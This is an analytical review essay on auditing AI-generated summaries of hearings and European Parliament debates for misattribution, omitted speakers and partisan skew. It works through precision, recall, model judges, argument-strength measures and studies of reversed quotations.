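Suppose a summary contains 12 attributed claims, of which 9 are correct, and the transcript contains 20 important statements. If each correct claim covers a different one of the 20, precision (the share of attributed claims that are correct) is 9/12 = 0.75, and recall (the share of important statements the summary correctly reports) is 9/20 = 0.45.

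The numerators of precision and recall can differ. If two of the nine correct claims reported unimportant remarks, precision would stay at 0.75 but recall would drop to 7/20, or 0.35. A single claim such as "both witnesses opposed the closure" could also cover two important statements. Twelve claims are too few to judge a summarizer reliably. Even if its errors were independent, 9 correct claims out of 12 would be compatible with a true precision from about 47% to 91%.

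These formulas avoid the problem with paraphrases when applied by hand to the doughnut debate, with one claim for each speaker. The faithful summary and the paraphrase both score 1 for precision and recall. The reversal scores 1/3 for each. The summary without Ringo has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3.

Recall depends on who decides which statements are important. The deposition tool built by Farzi and colleagues already checks a summary against a list of key facts. To measure attribution recall, it would also have to check that the summary credits each fact to the right person. The auditor should settle the list before reading any summaries, because it's tempting to decide afterwards that anything left out wasn't important.

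Precision also excludes disputed statements that a summary presents as fact, because they name no speaker. A summarizer could raise its precision by omitting the speaker's name whenever the attribution was uncertain, so an audit should count those statements too.

### Model judges

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades the output of another. The judge receives the transcript, the summary and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict or a score. It can check whether the summary attributes each claim to the right speaker if instructed to, but the instructions often omit this check.

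In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32B grades summaries of legislative transcripts on information coverage, factual alignment (adding no outside details or numbers), coherent argument and political neutrality. A summary that swapped two legislators' positions could score well on all four, because it would add nothing from outside the transcript. The judge in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) compares news summaries for political fairness. Its five criteria cover equal and proportional representation, neutral tone, the inclusion of important figures, and preserving the original tone toward them. None of them measures whether the summary attributes each argument to the right person.

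Even with suitable instructions, automated judges miss many errors. Those that Ramnath and colleagues tested on chat summaries were moderately good at spotting misattributed speakers but close to chance at spotting changed meaning. This suggests that software can do a first check of the speakers, while people concentrate on speech act, content and polarity.

Giving a language model a longer list of errors to look for doesn't make it much better at judging summaries. Ramnath and colleagues also asked models whether a summary contained anything false or invented. Replacing a simple definition with their detailed list of error types raised balanced accuracy from 65.4% to 68.4% for Claude and from 66.1% to 67.2% for GPT-5, but lowered it from 64.4% to 61.0% for Llama 3.1 70B.

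Another approach is to have several judges debate whether a summary is faithful. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), each judge starts with an assigned stance. A single judge may accept fluent text too readily, while one that has to attack the summary must at least look for a fault. It may also find fault with accurate summaries. That would probably be acceptable for an official record, where someone can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but less so for a volunteer group with hundreds of hearings to check.

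The same paper gives judges a third option, "ambiguous", for summaries that informed readers could reasonably interpret in different ways. One of its categories covers sentences that assert nothing, such as questions and fragments. Testimony would include other ambiguous cases, such as the engineer's "Yes" to "You never read the warning, did you?" Without the third option, a judge would have to label a summary of that answer faithful or unfaithful.

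GPT-5.5 did much better as a judge than GPT-5, though on an easier task. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used it to label each sentence of a news summary as supported by the article, contradicted by it or unverifiable. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 94% of 880 sentences from 90 summaries, with an F1 score of 0.91. When most sentences are accurate, a judge that approves everything will usually be right, but the F1 score suggests that GPT-5.5 was doing more than this. The task was easier because news articles are much shorter than hearings and their writers have already identified who said what.

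The examples in an AI judge's instructions can make it too lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge on answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples showed acceptable answers, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than the human consensus did. Skewing the examples equally far toward rejected answers had no comparable effect. The judge's agreement with people was poor in any case, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.36, compared with 0.69 between the human annotators. A judge whose instructions mainly show good summaries could therefore score summaries too highly.

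### Political leanings of judges

Research on the politics of AI judges has mostly looked at how they grade neutrality or bias, which leaves more room for opinion than checking who said what. In the largest of these comparisons, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four models with different documented leanings (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) to rate articles about 1,394 members of government. Each article had a version from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok.

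The judges differed greatly in strictness. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, though their ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale 88% of the time. All four also rated Grokipedia the more biased of the two, but Grok's ratings showed the smallest gap, which might reflect some leniency toward its own writing. In an audit of hearing summaries, if one judge graded the summaries of Republican speeches and another graded those of Democratic speeches, the difference in strictness alone could produce an apparent partisan skew.

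Judge models can agree with each other without being neutral, as a small calibration test in *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) shows. Khetan and Khetan chose Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because in their own experiments these were, respectively, the rightmost, the leftmost and a fairly central model. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the judges gave a left-leaning text an average of 50.1, a right-leaning text −62.3 and a balanced text 15.5. They hardly differed over the balanced text, although their average score placed it left of centre, and their agreement across the benchmark was high (kappa 0.84 to 0.91).

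The offset may come from the scale rather than the judges' politics. The score adds up ten traits, half classed as liberal and half as conservative. One trait, nuanced pragmatism, seems to count as liberal, but a balanced text shows it almost by definition. Either way, averaging the three judges' scores wouldn't have revealed the offset.

Models can also agree with each other more than people do. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether models, including itself, helped equally well with requests from opposing political sides. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of cases and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Some disagreements arose because the graders applied different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a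 pair of responses in which one only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs for unequal substance.

A more direct test is to hide the political identities from the judge. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures how models treat countries in international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its main judge. Masking the countries' names had only a minor effect on the scores, and a second judge, GLM-4.7, produced consistent rankings of the models. Masking should suit attribution even better, because a judge can check who said what using labels such as "Speaker 1", without knowing anyone's party. It won't always hide which side a speaker is on, since a speech about abortion or taxes often reveals it.

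## Which speakers drop out of debate summaries

Speakers in the middle of a long debate are the most likely to be left out of its summary. Cunningham and colleagues found this in summaries of European Parliament debates by five language models. Speeches in languages other than English scored lower, and most of the models covered left-of-centre groups more fully than other groups.

The researchers work at University College Dublin, which has since worked with the University of Strathclyde and Transparency International EU to build ParliView, a public AI platform about the Parliament's work. *Accountable AI for a transparent European Parliament?* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) invited people to see it in Brussels on 1 October. Citizens who rely on such a site cannot easily tell when it leaves out a speech.

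### Flat and hierarchical summaries

The 50 debates date from 2005 and 2006 and contain 1,242 speeches by 708 people. The models were two small open-weight ones, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3, along with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

Each model wrote English summaries of two versions of every transcript: the original, in which members speak their own languages, and the Parliament's official English translation. The models used four procedures on each version and produced 2,000 summaries in all.

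1. **Flat:** the model reads the whole transcript and writes the summary in one step.
2. **Flat with a request:** the prompt also tells the model to give equal attention to all speakers.
3. **One-level hierarchical:** the model first summarizes each speech separately, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combines these short summaries.
4. **Two-level hierarchical:** the model adds a layer in between. It summarizes all the issues together, then all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals, and combines the results.

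In the bridge hearing, the second layer's list of positions would put the witness's denial next to the suggestion he was denying, even if the two were twenty turns apart in the transcript.

To score a speaker, another model reconstructed that person's contribution from the summary alone, and software compared the result with the original speech. The researchers then used regression, which estimates how much one feature changes the score when the others stay the same. For speaking order, the basic equation is:

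log(m / (1 − m)) = b0 + b1x + b2x²

Here m is the expected score and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last. The squared term lets the score fall towards the middle of the debate and then rise again. Other terms account for the language of the speech, whether the model read it in translation, and the summarizing procedure. A separate regression compares party groups, adjusting for speaking order.

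### Speakers in the middle

With flat summarization, all five models covered speakers in the middle of a debate less well than other speakers, though GPT-5 was the least affected. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out so many speakers that the researchers couldn't tell whether these two models also treated parties differently.

Asking for equal attention did not reduce the effect. Summarizing each speech first did not reliably help either, and it made the effect worse with Phi-4 and Gemma 3. This may be because some speeches still fall in the middle when the 25 short summaries are put together. Only the two-level procedure evened out the differences in all five models.

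An earlier version of the study, *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation* (2025), shows who gained and lost from the extra layer. It used different models and a more recent set of 93 debates, from 2019 to 2025, with 2,976 speeches. All its procedures began by summarizing each speech, so its baseline was the one-level procedure.

The published coefficients give the expected score at any point in a debate. For Phi-4 with the one-level procedure, b0 is −1.763, b1 is −3.521 and b2 is 4.523. For a speaker halfway through, x is 0.5 and the right-hand side of the equation is −2.39. The expected score is therefore 1 / (1 + e^2.39), or 0.08. The other scores in this table come from the same calculation.

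| Model | Procedure | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | One-level | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| | One-level with a request | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | Two-level | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | One-level | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| | One-level with a request | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| | Two-level | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | One-level | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
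| | One-level with a request | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| | Two-level | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | One-level | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| | One-level with a request | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| | Two-level | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

These scores are much lower than those in the doughnut debate, presumably because the software rescales them so that unrelated texts score about zero. Only the differences within the table are informative.

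The extra layer made coverage more equal in every model, but often by reducing it for the speakers who had the most. With Claude, the first speaker's coverage fell considerably and the middle speaker's did not rise. With Phi-4, coverage rose from 0.08 to 0.13 for the middle speaker but fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for the last. Coverage rose for all three positions only with GPT-4.1.

Asking for equal attention also improved GPT-4.1's summaries. They covered the first and middle speakers better than the two-level summaries did, though coverage of the last speaker still lagged. Part of this gain came from length, since these summaries were about a quarter longer. For an editor with enough space, a longer summary that covers most speakers well might be better than a shorter one that covers everyone equally but thinly.

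The dip in the middle is a known weakness of language models, often called "lost in the middle". *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) found a stronger position effect in the base versions of Llama 2, which were trained only to predict text, than in the versions that Meta had also trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the effect arises before models are trained to follow instructions, which would help explain why a request in the prompt often does little to reduce it.

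But the order of speakers in the debates may explain part of the dip. The member responsible for a report and the European Commission usually speak near the beginning, and often again at the end. A human summarizer would probably give them more space too. The regression compares speeches in their original order, so it can't separate the effect of a speech's position from that of its importance.

Shuffling the speeches and summarizing them again would show whether speakers drop out because of their position or because their speeches matter less. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a similar experiment on social media by Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), who sorted tweets by dialect before having models summarize them. The summaries could favour whichever dialect group came first. Since the experimenters chose the order, the importance of the tweets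 can't explain that result. An order effect can therefore favour a whole group of speakers, for instance if a committee always calls the majority's witnesses first.

### Speeches in other languages

Models learn less about lower-resource languages, which have little text to train on, such as Latvian or Maltese. Cunningham and colleagues expected speakers of these languages to fare worse in summaries when the model read the original speeches. They did, but they also fared worse when the model read the official English translations. Language had a smaller effect than speaking order.

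For speeches in the middle of a debate, both Claude models scored lower on every group of non-English languages than on English. Hierarchical summarization gave no clear benefit except with Haiku 4.5 on medium-resource languages. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 showed no language gap for these speeches, but only because they covered them badly in every language.

The researchers suggest that the official translations may have lost information. The Parliament often translates through a relay language, so a Latvian speech might be translated into German or French first and then into English. A mistake at the first step would carry over into the summary and lower its score, because the software compares the summary with the speech in its original language.

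Another, less worrying explanation is that multilingual embeddings work less well for languages with little training text. Comparing an English reconstruction with a Latvian speech requires these embeddings, which represent words from both languages in the same space. As a result, even a perfect English account of the Latvian speech might score below a perfect account of an English one. The researchers acknowledge the limits of multilingual embeddings and that their data contain few speeches in the smallest languages.

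A simple check would be to score good human English translations of a sample of speeches the same way. If the human translations from Latvian also scored low, most of the gap would come from the measurement. Until someone does this, the language result is the least certain of the three.

### Party groups

Phi-4's hierarchical summaries covered left-of-centre groups better than the others. This gap became visible only after the researchers had addressed the effect of speaking order, because Phi-4's flat summaries left out too many speakers to compare parties. The hierarchical procedures included more of them. The Claude models showed a similar gap.

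The difference came mainly from recall, which points to omission bias. The summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said. A reader would find less of what conservatives argued, but no more invented statements attributed to them than usual.

In the earlier version, which used newer debates, Claude Sonnet 3.7 also covered The Left, the most left-wing group, more faithfully than the other groups. The difference was largest with Identity and Democracy, a group of nationalist and far-right parties. Because a similar tilt appeared in two sets of debates more than a decade apart, it is less likely to have come from a few unusual speeches.

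It is harder to say why this happens. Group size alone is a poor explanation, because the largest group in the Parliament was the centre-right European People's Party. Unpopular opinions may be at a disadvantage, though. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarized 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes life. All the models were worse at representing views that the participants who held them considered minority views. A summarizer that merges similar positions can add a tenth supporter of a proposal to an existing point, but it has no obvious place for the only person who objects on constitutional grounds.

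The models may also handle some parties' language better than others'. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measured how well models predict text from manifestos and parliamentary speeches. In most languages, the results differed significantly by party. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that models translate European Parliament speeches better for some parties than for others. Neither result shows that the same parties fare worse in summaries, but uneven translation could contribute to such a gap when a model summarizes a debate in twenty languages. The party regression controlled for speaking order but not for language, so language differences could explain some of the gap between parties.

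### A section for every group

A designer can reserve space for each party so that fair coverage doesn't depend on the model. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari (2026) describe ParliamentRAG, which they built to do this for Italy's Chamber of Deputies. It searches 40,416 speeches for passages on a topic and writes one section for each of the ten parliamentary groups. If it finds nothing from a group, it reports that.

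One test compared ParliamentRAG with Google's NotebookLM on 15 policy topics. NotebookLM relied only on written instructions to cover every parliamentary group, but it used Gemini 3, a newer and stronger model than ParliamentRAG's GPT-4o. ParliamentRAG quoted at least one member from 97% of the groups, compared with 95% for NotebookLM. With ten groups and 15 topics, the difference is about three cases in 150.

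Six experts, including parliamentary journalists and policy analysts, then compared the answers without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point scale, they gave ParliamentRAG 4.66 for perceived balance and NotebookLM 4.48. None of the differences in the expert ratings was statistically significant.

The more useful result may be that NotebookLM did well with instructions alone. Ten groups are easier to cover than 25 speakers, and a model can check them off one by one, so a request that lists every speaker by name might work better than a general request for equal attention. The comparison can't show whether this is true, because NotebookLM also received about 300 passages per topic that ParliamentRAG's search had selected as relevant.

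A system that reserves space for each group must also choose who speaks for it. ParliamentRAG picks one main representative per group by calculating each member's "authority" on the topic from their profession, education, committee seats, bills and speeches. A backbencher who disagrees with the party line would probably score low and could be left out of a summary that covers all ten groups. That would be a serious omission when the main story of the debate is a split within a party.

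### Weaknesses in the scores

The European Parliament results rest on BERTScore, which is poor at detecting when a summary reverses what someone said. *LexFlip* (2026) gives an extreme example, using French legal sentences changed to mean the opposite. One version of BERTScore gave the reversed sentences an average score of 0.982, compared with 1.000 for the unchanged sentences and 0.193 for unrelated statutes. An entailment model did much better, ranking 93.3% of the items correctly, though it gave a sentence paired with itself an entailment score of only 0.78.

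However, embeddings are somewhat sensitive to reversals. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that a reversal usually changes a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase changes nearly every word. When the number of shared words wasn't matched, reversals moved the embeddings less than paraphrases did in all 180 cases. When the researchers matched it, reversals moved them more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

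This correction is of limited help to the European Parliament study, because a summary can reverse a member's position by changing a single word. The experiments are therefore good evidence of which speakers summaries leave out, but weak evidence of whose positions they reverse.

Speakers missing from a summary get a precision of 1, which also makes omission look like the main problem. Suppose a summary mentions all ten speakers from one party, with a precision of 0.6 each, but only five of the ten from another, with a precision of 0.5 each. The second party's average precision is then (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.75, compared with 0.6 for the first. The second party looks more accurately reported, even though the summary was less accurate about every one of its speakers that it mentioned.

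So the lack of a clear precision gap against right-of-centre groups doesn't show that the models reported them accurately. A fairer test would calculate precision only for speakers who appear in the summary, and the researchers could probably do this with their existing data.

Memorized training data is another possible source of error, because debates from 2005 and 2006 have been freely available for many years. Europarl, a collection of the Parliament's proceedings, is part of *The Pile* (2021), a large public training dataset, and *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists it too. The developers of GPT-5 and Claude don't publish their training data in such detail, but it would be surprising if it didn't include these speeches.

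A model that has memorized a debate could fill in what it missed from memory, making its summaries look better than they would for a new hearing. The model that reconstructs each speaker's contribution might also have memorized the speech and added something the summary left out. A manual check found its extractions 96% accurate, which suggests that this was rare. Memorization can't easily explain why speakers in the middle do worse, and the newer debates in the earlier version had the same dip. But it might well widen the language gap. Lucie's developers took separate French, English, German and Spanish texts from Europarl, and a model trained on such a mixture would have memorized original German speeches better than Latvian ones.

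### Arguments for and against a proposal

A summary can mention every speaker and still misrepresent a debate if it drops most of one side's reasons. Researchers can test for this by estimating speakers' political positions from their original speeches and from the summaries, then comparing the two. Greene, Cross and Greene presented such a comparison, *Machine Minds and Political Divides*, at a political science conference in 2025. They report in the abstract, without giving figures, that the summaries introduce bias.

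Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, measure the arguments instead. Members of the European Parliament argue for or against the numbered provisions of a resolution. The researchers map these arguments, linking each one to the provision or earlier argument it supports or attacks. They make one map from the debate and one from its summary, then compare how strong each provision is in the two maps, given the arguments for and against it.

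A provision starts with a strength of 0.5, meaning that nobody has yet tipped the balance. Each argument starts at 0.2. The supporting arguments combine as follows, and the opposing ones do the same:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − s1)(1 − s2) … (1 − sn)

Each further argument adds something, but less than the one before, and the total never exceeds 1. The strength of the provision is then:

0.5 + 0.5 × (combined support − combined opposition)

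Suppose the committee in the bridge hearing debates whether to close all cracked bridges to trucks, and hears three arguments on each side, each with a strength of 0.2. Each side has a combined strength of 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488, so they cancel out and the provision stays at 0.50. If the summary leaves out two of the opponents' arguments, the opposition's strength falls to 0.2. The provision then rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2), or 0.64, which makes a disputed proposal look fairly popular. If the summary had kept one argument from each side, the provision would have stayed at 0.50.

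Arguments can also strengthen or weaken each other. If an argument has a strength of 0.2, a rebuttal of the same strength lowers it to 0.16, and a supporting argument of the same strength raises it to 0.36.

The main measure is balance-consistency, the share of provisions that stay on the same side of 0.5 in the summary as in the debate. The researchers report it for two debates. Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku (probably the 4.5 versions) both summarized each debate in one step.

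| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Entailment score | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Balance-consistency | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Share of provisions within 0.1 of their strength in the debate | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average share of arguments in favour (0.53 in debate 1, 0.50 in debate 2) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

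BERTScore gives the summaries nearly the same scores. For the first debate, the entailment model scores Haiku's summary higher, although that summary distorts the balance more. No provision in Haiku's summary of the second debate is within 0.1 of its original strength.

The researchers examine one provision from that debate, which asked the Commission and member states to continue the Better Regulation programme and report on progress. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, slightly favouring the opponents. It rose to 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's, which looks like near-consensus. Haiku's summary kept three arguments for the provision and only one against, Kyriacos Triantaphyllides's complaint that helping large companies could worsen inequality. Sonnet's had five for and six against.

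This example shows how a summary can turn a dispute into agreement, but the exact numbers are somewhat doubtful. Three arguments for and one against, each with a strength of 0.2, would give 0.64. The rise from 0.64 to 0.89 must come from other sentences in the summary that strengthen or weaken those four arguments. Arguments in the map of a summary can also support each other in a circle, which may push the strengths up further, whereas arguments in the map of a debate can only affect earlier ones. For Sonnet's summary, the same simple calculation with five arguments for and six against gives 0.47, exactly the strength in the debate.

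Comparing a long debate to a short summary raises a more general problem. The debates in the dataset contain between 107 and 198 arguments. When both sides have many arguments, each side's combined strength gets close to 1 and the two cancel out, even if one side has twice as many arguments as the other.

| Text | Arguments for | Arguments against | Strength of the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 40 | 20 | 0.51 |
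| Summary with the same proportions | 4 | 2 | 0.62 |

The summary in this example is perfectly proportional but would fail the test of staying within 0.1. This effect probably accounts for some of the reported distortion. Four of the seven provisions whose strengths the researchers list for the second debate stood at 0.50, which could mean a real tie or just a great many arguments. Balance-consistency is also very sensitive around 0.50, because a move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a failure while a move from 0.51 to 0.90 doesn't.

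The last row of the results table avoids the problem because it only counts arguments. By that measure, Sonnet kept the balance almost perfectly in both debates, on average across the provisions. Haiku favoured the supporters, especially in the second debate, where the share of arguments in favour rose from 0.50 to 0.65. These results strongly support the claim that Haiku left out too much opposition in that debate, but not the claim that both models badly distorted the balance.

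The results change little with other starting strengths. When each argument started at 0.15 or 0.25 instead of 0.2, balance-consistency ranged from 0.19 to 0.60, and none of the provisions in Haiku's second summary came within 0.1.

The maps also contain mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified which arguments support or attack others, and it was right on 68% of 481 pairs labelled by experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 74%, but the researchers chose Haiku to save money. The experts found the task hard too, agreeing with each other on 76.6% of pairs overall.

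Some links in the Better Regulation example look doubtful. One of Haiku's three supporting arguments is that isolation is not an option and that the EU must ensure growth and jobs, which is not about regulation. Sonnet's summary counts Godfrey Bloom's remark that politicians nearly always waste the money they spend as an opposing argument. Three of the six opposing arguments come from Triantaphyllides, because the summary spread his speech over three sentences. If it had put them in one sentence, it would have appeared to weaken the opposition without removing any of its content.

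The figures cover only two debates and are too noisy to show how often AI summaries tilt a debate. The method is most useful for finding provisions that a person should check, since it lists the arguments behind each score. The maps also don't record who made each argument, so a summary that credited supporters of the resolution with every objection and opponents with all the praise would get the same score as a correct one.

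## Whether errors favour a political side

A summarizer can misreport one party more often than another without treating the two differently. Suppose a model misattributes 3% of statements by people who speak early in a hearing and 9% of statements by people in the middle, whoever they are. The majority has 80% of its speakers early and the rest in the middle, while the minority has only 40% early. If everyone makes the same number of statements, the error rates are:

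majority: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 9% = 4.2%

minority: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 9% = 6.6%

The minority would have good reason to complain about this gap, but it disappears if an auditor compares only people who spoke at the same stage of the hearing. It is therefore not partisan skew, which is a difference between political sides that remains after allowing for other causes.

Speaking order can also hide a real skew. Here the model has a higher error rate for the majority's speakers at both stages, even though their error rate is lower overall.

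| | Errors, early speakers | Errors, middle speakers | Share of speakers who are early | Errors, all speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5% | 11% | 80% | 6.2% |
| Minority | 3% | 9% | 40% | 6.6% |

It isn't always obvious which causes an auditor should adjust for. If the chair calls the majority's witnesses first, the order is itself political, and the summary favours the majority even though the model has no political bias. Developers need the adjusted gap to fix the model, but readers deciding whether to trust the summary also need the unadjusted one.

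Comparing the parties' error rates doesn't show which party the errors help. If a summary says that a Republican endorsed a Democratic bill she opposed, it misreports a Republican in a way that helps the Democrats. Summaries could misreport both parties equally often, and most of the errors could still favour the same one. An audit therefore has to record which party each error helps as well as the speaker's party.

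### Fame, gender and race

Models are better at attributing quotations to famous people, and parties seldom have equal numbers of famous members, especially when one of them is in government. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who had written each of several thousand quotations. Accuracy rose with the author's fame, so they matched authors by number of Google results before comparing groups. Their main collection has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

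Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author only about a quarter of the time. All 11 models did better with white authors, particularly white men.

Another test by Berman and colleagues is closer to summarizing a transcript that prints the speaker's name, a task that has little to do with recalling an author from memory. They gave the model a quotation and its author, among four similar quotations and their authors, and asked it to summarize briefly the context in which someone had written the quotation. The models often left out the author, and did so least for white men. The researchers call this "suppression". In a summary of a debate, it might produce "Senator Hale argued" for one speaker and "one senator argued" for another.

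The model was not asked for the author's name in that test and had only one sentence for its answer, so leaving the name out was hardly a mistake. The difference between groups is more worrying. Berman and colleagues did not test political parties, but most women and most Black members in the US Congress are Democrats. A model that left out their names more often would create a gap between the parties, even if the cause was not political.

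### What political-bias tests measure

Many tests of political bias are questionnaires in which a model has to choose between opinions. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) gave seven models 372 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on 31 topics in US politics. For each pair, they asked which statement the model agreed with, which it found more persuasive and which it would vote for. GPT-4o chose the left-leaning statement 98% of the time. Only Mistral Small, which chose it 49% of the time, showed no clear preference.

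Because few people use chatbots by giving them quizzes, three political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, measured how users perceive ordinary answers. Harrison (2025) describes their study in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, written for Stanford's business school. More than 10,000 people in the US rated answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. The perceived slant was four times as strong for OpenAI's models as for Google's. On average, ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral.

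Hall acknowledges that an answer can seem neutral but be wrong, or be correct without seeming neutral. This is a serious limitation for summaries of hearings, because an accurate summary may well look slanted if one side called six witnesses and the other called one. The researchers also found that telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less biased, and that these answers used more words like "complex" and "balance". A summarizer that wrote this way about a witness who was certain would misreport her.

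A third method, which Anthropic used in its 2025 even-handedness test, compares how well a model helps with paired requests from opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model can pass by arguing both cases equally well, without keeping track of who said what.

These tests measure opinions, tone and helpfulness without giving the model a source to report. When a model summarises a proceeding, the transcript usually shows who took which position. A political leaning could still matter where the transcript is unclear, such as when a speaker is unnamed or a witness answers "yes" to a negative question. The model then has to guess, and what it has learned about the parties may influence the guess.

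Even when a model guesses a speaker's position, its errors needn't favour the side it leans towards. If it guesses from party, it might report a Republican who supports gun control as an opponent, and a Democrat who opposes it as a supporter. Such errors would misrepresent dissenters in both parties and might leave no gap between the parties' average error rates. This is conjecture, but a test that compared only those averages would miss the errors.

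### Reversed quotations in generated news

Yoo and Shin also tested how models treat the opinions of people they quote, which is much closer to attribution. Each model received ten short statements on a topic from invented people. The mix ranged from one left-leaning and nine right-leaning statements to nine left-leaning and one right-leaning. The seven models wrote 10,850 news articles from these statements. GPT-4o then checked whether each person quoted in an article kept the political stance of their original statement.

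According to GPT-4o, the models reversed between 33% and 38% of the quotations. The columns for right-leaning and left-leaning people in this table come from Yoo and Shin's published counts.

| Model | Left-leaning choices in the questionnaire | Quotations reversed | Reversed, right-leaning people | Reversed, left-leaning people | Share of reversals that went from right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
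| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 38% | 42% | 35% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 33% | 34% | 32% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 36% | 37% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 34% | 36% | 33% | 53% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49% | 34% | 36% | 31% | 54% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73% | 33% | 35% | 31% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 34% | 45% | 23% | 67% |

The DeepSeek model reversed the positions of right-leaning people about twice as often as those of left-leaning people. For most of the other models the difference was only a few points, and for GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen model it could be due to chance.

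The models' questionnaire answers did not predict these results well. GPT-4o had the strongest preference for left-leaning statements, but its reversals were the most evenly balanced. Mistral Small had no preference, but its reversals were slightly more lopsided than GPT-4o's. The DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5 32B made almost the same choices in the questionnaire but treated quotations very differently. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model with further training, and that training probably accounts for much of the difference.

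All seven models in Yoo and Shin's study quoted slightly more right-leaning than left-leaning people, counted by the speakers' original stance. Yoo and Shin report that six of the seven quoted left-leaning people more often, but their count includes only people whose stance the models preserved. Those six models included right-leaning speakers in their articles but preserved their stances less often than those of left-leaning speakers.

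The instructions described the model as a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage". They required direct quotations to be verbatim but allowed the model to "combine, reorder, or rewrite statements to fit your stance". Some of the reversals may therefore have come from following instructions that would not be used for ordinary summaries of proceedings, so the results do not show that AI summaries in general reverse a third of what people say.

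The statements were synthetic too. GPT-3.5 had rewritten them from an earlier collection in explicit and implicit versions. One of the implicit right-leaning statements on abortion is "I think society should do more to defend those who cannot speak for themselves." This sentence doesn't mention abortion, and an article could quote it word for word in support of many other causes. GPT-3.5 may also have changed the meaning of some statements, in which case an accurate quotation would count as a reversal.

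The grading has a similar weakness. GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with two people on 150 articles, with a kappa of 0.994 for quotations. But a single model wrote all 150, they were all about immigration, and they used only explicit statements, so the check doesn't measure how well GPT-4o graded vaguer statements.

Yoo and Shin argue that if the task itself had caused the reversals, every model would have reversed nearly the same share. Seven models of different sizes from four developers did reverse similar shares, all within about five percentage points of each other, so a shared flaw in the prompt, the statements or the grading might explain the overall rate. Such a flaw is a less likely explanation for the DeepSeek model's reversals, which went in one direction twice as often as the other. This imbalance is therefore more credible than the overall rate, though it concerns one older model.

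The researchers also found that reversals tended to support the slant of the article they appeared in. The scoring partly explains this. Each reversal moved an article's political score by three points, more than the headline did, so several right-to-left reversals were likely to make an article count as left-leaning.

### Opinions that flip in rewriting

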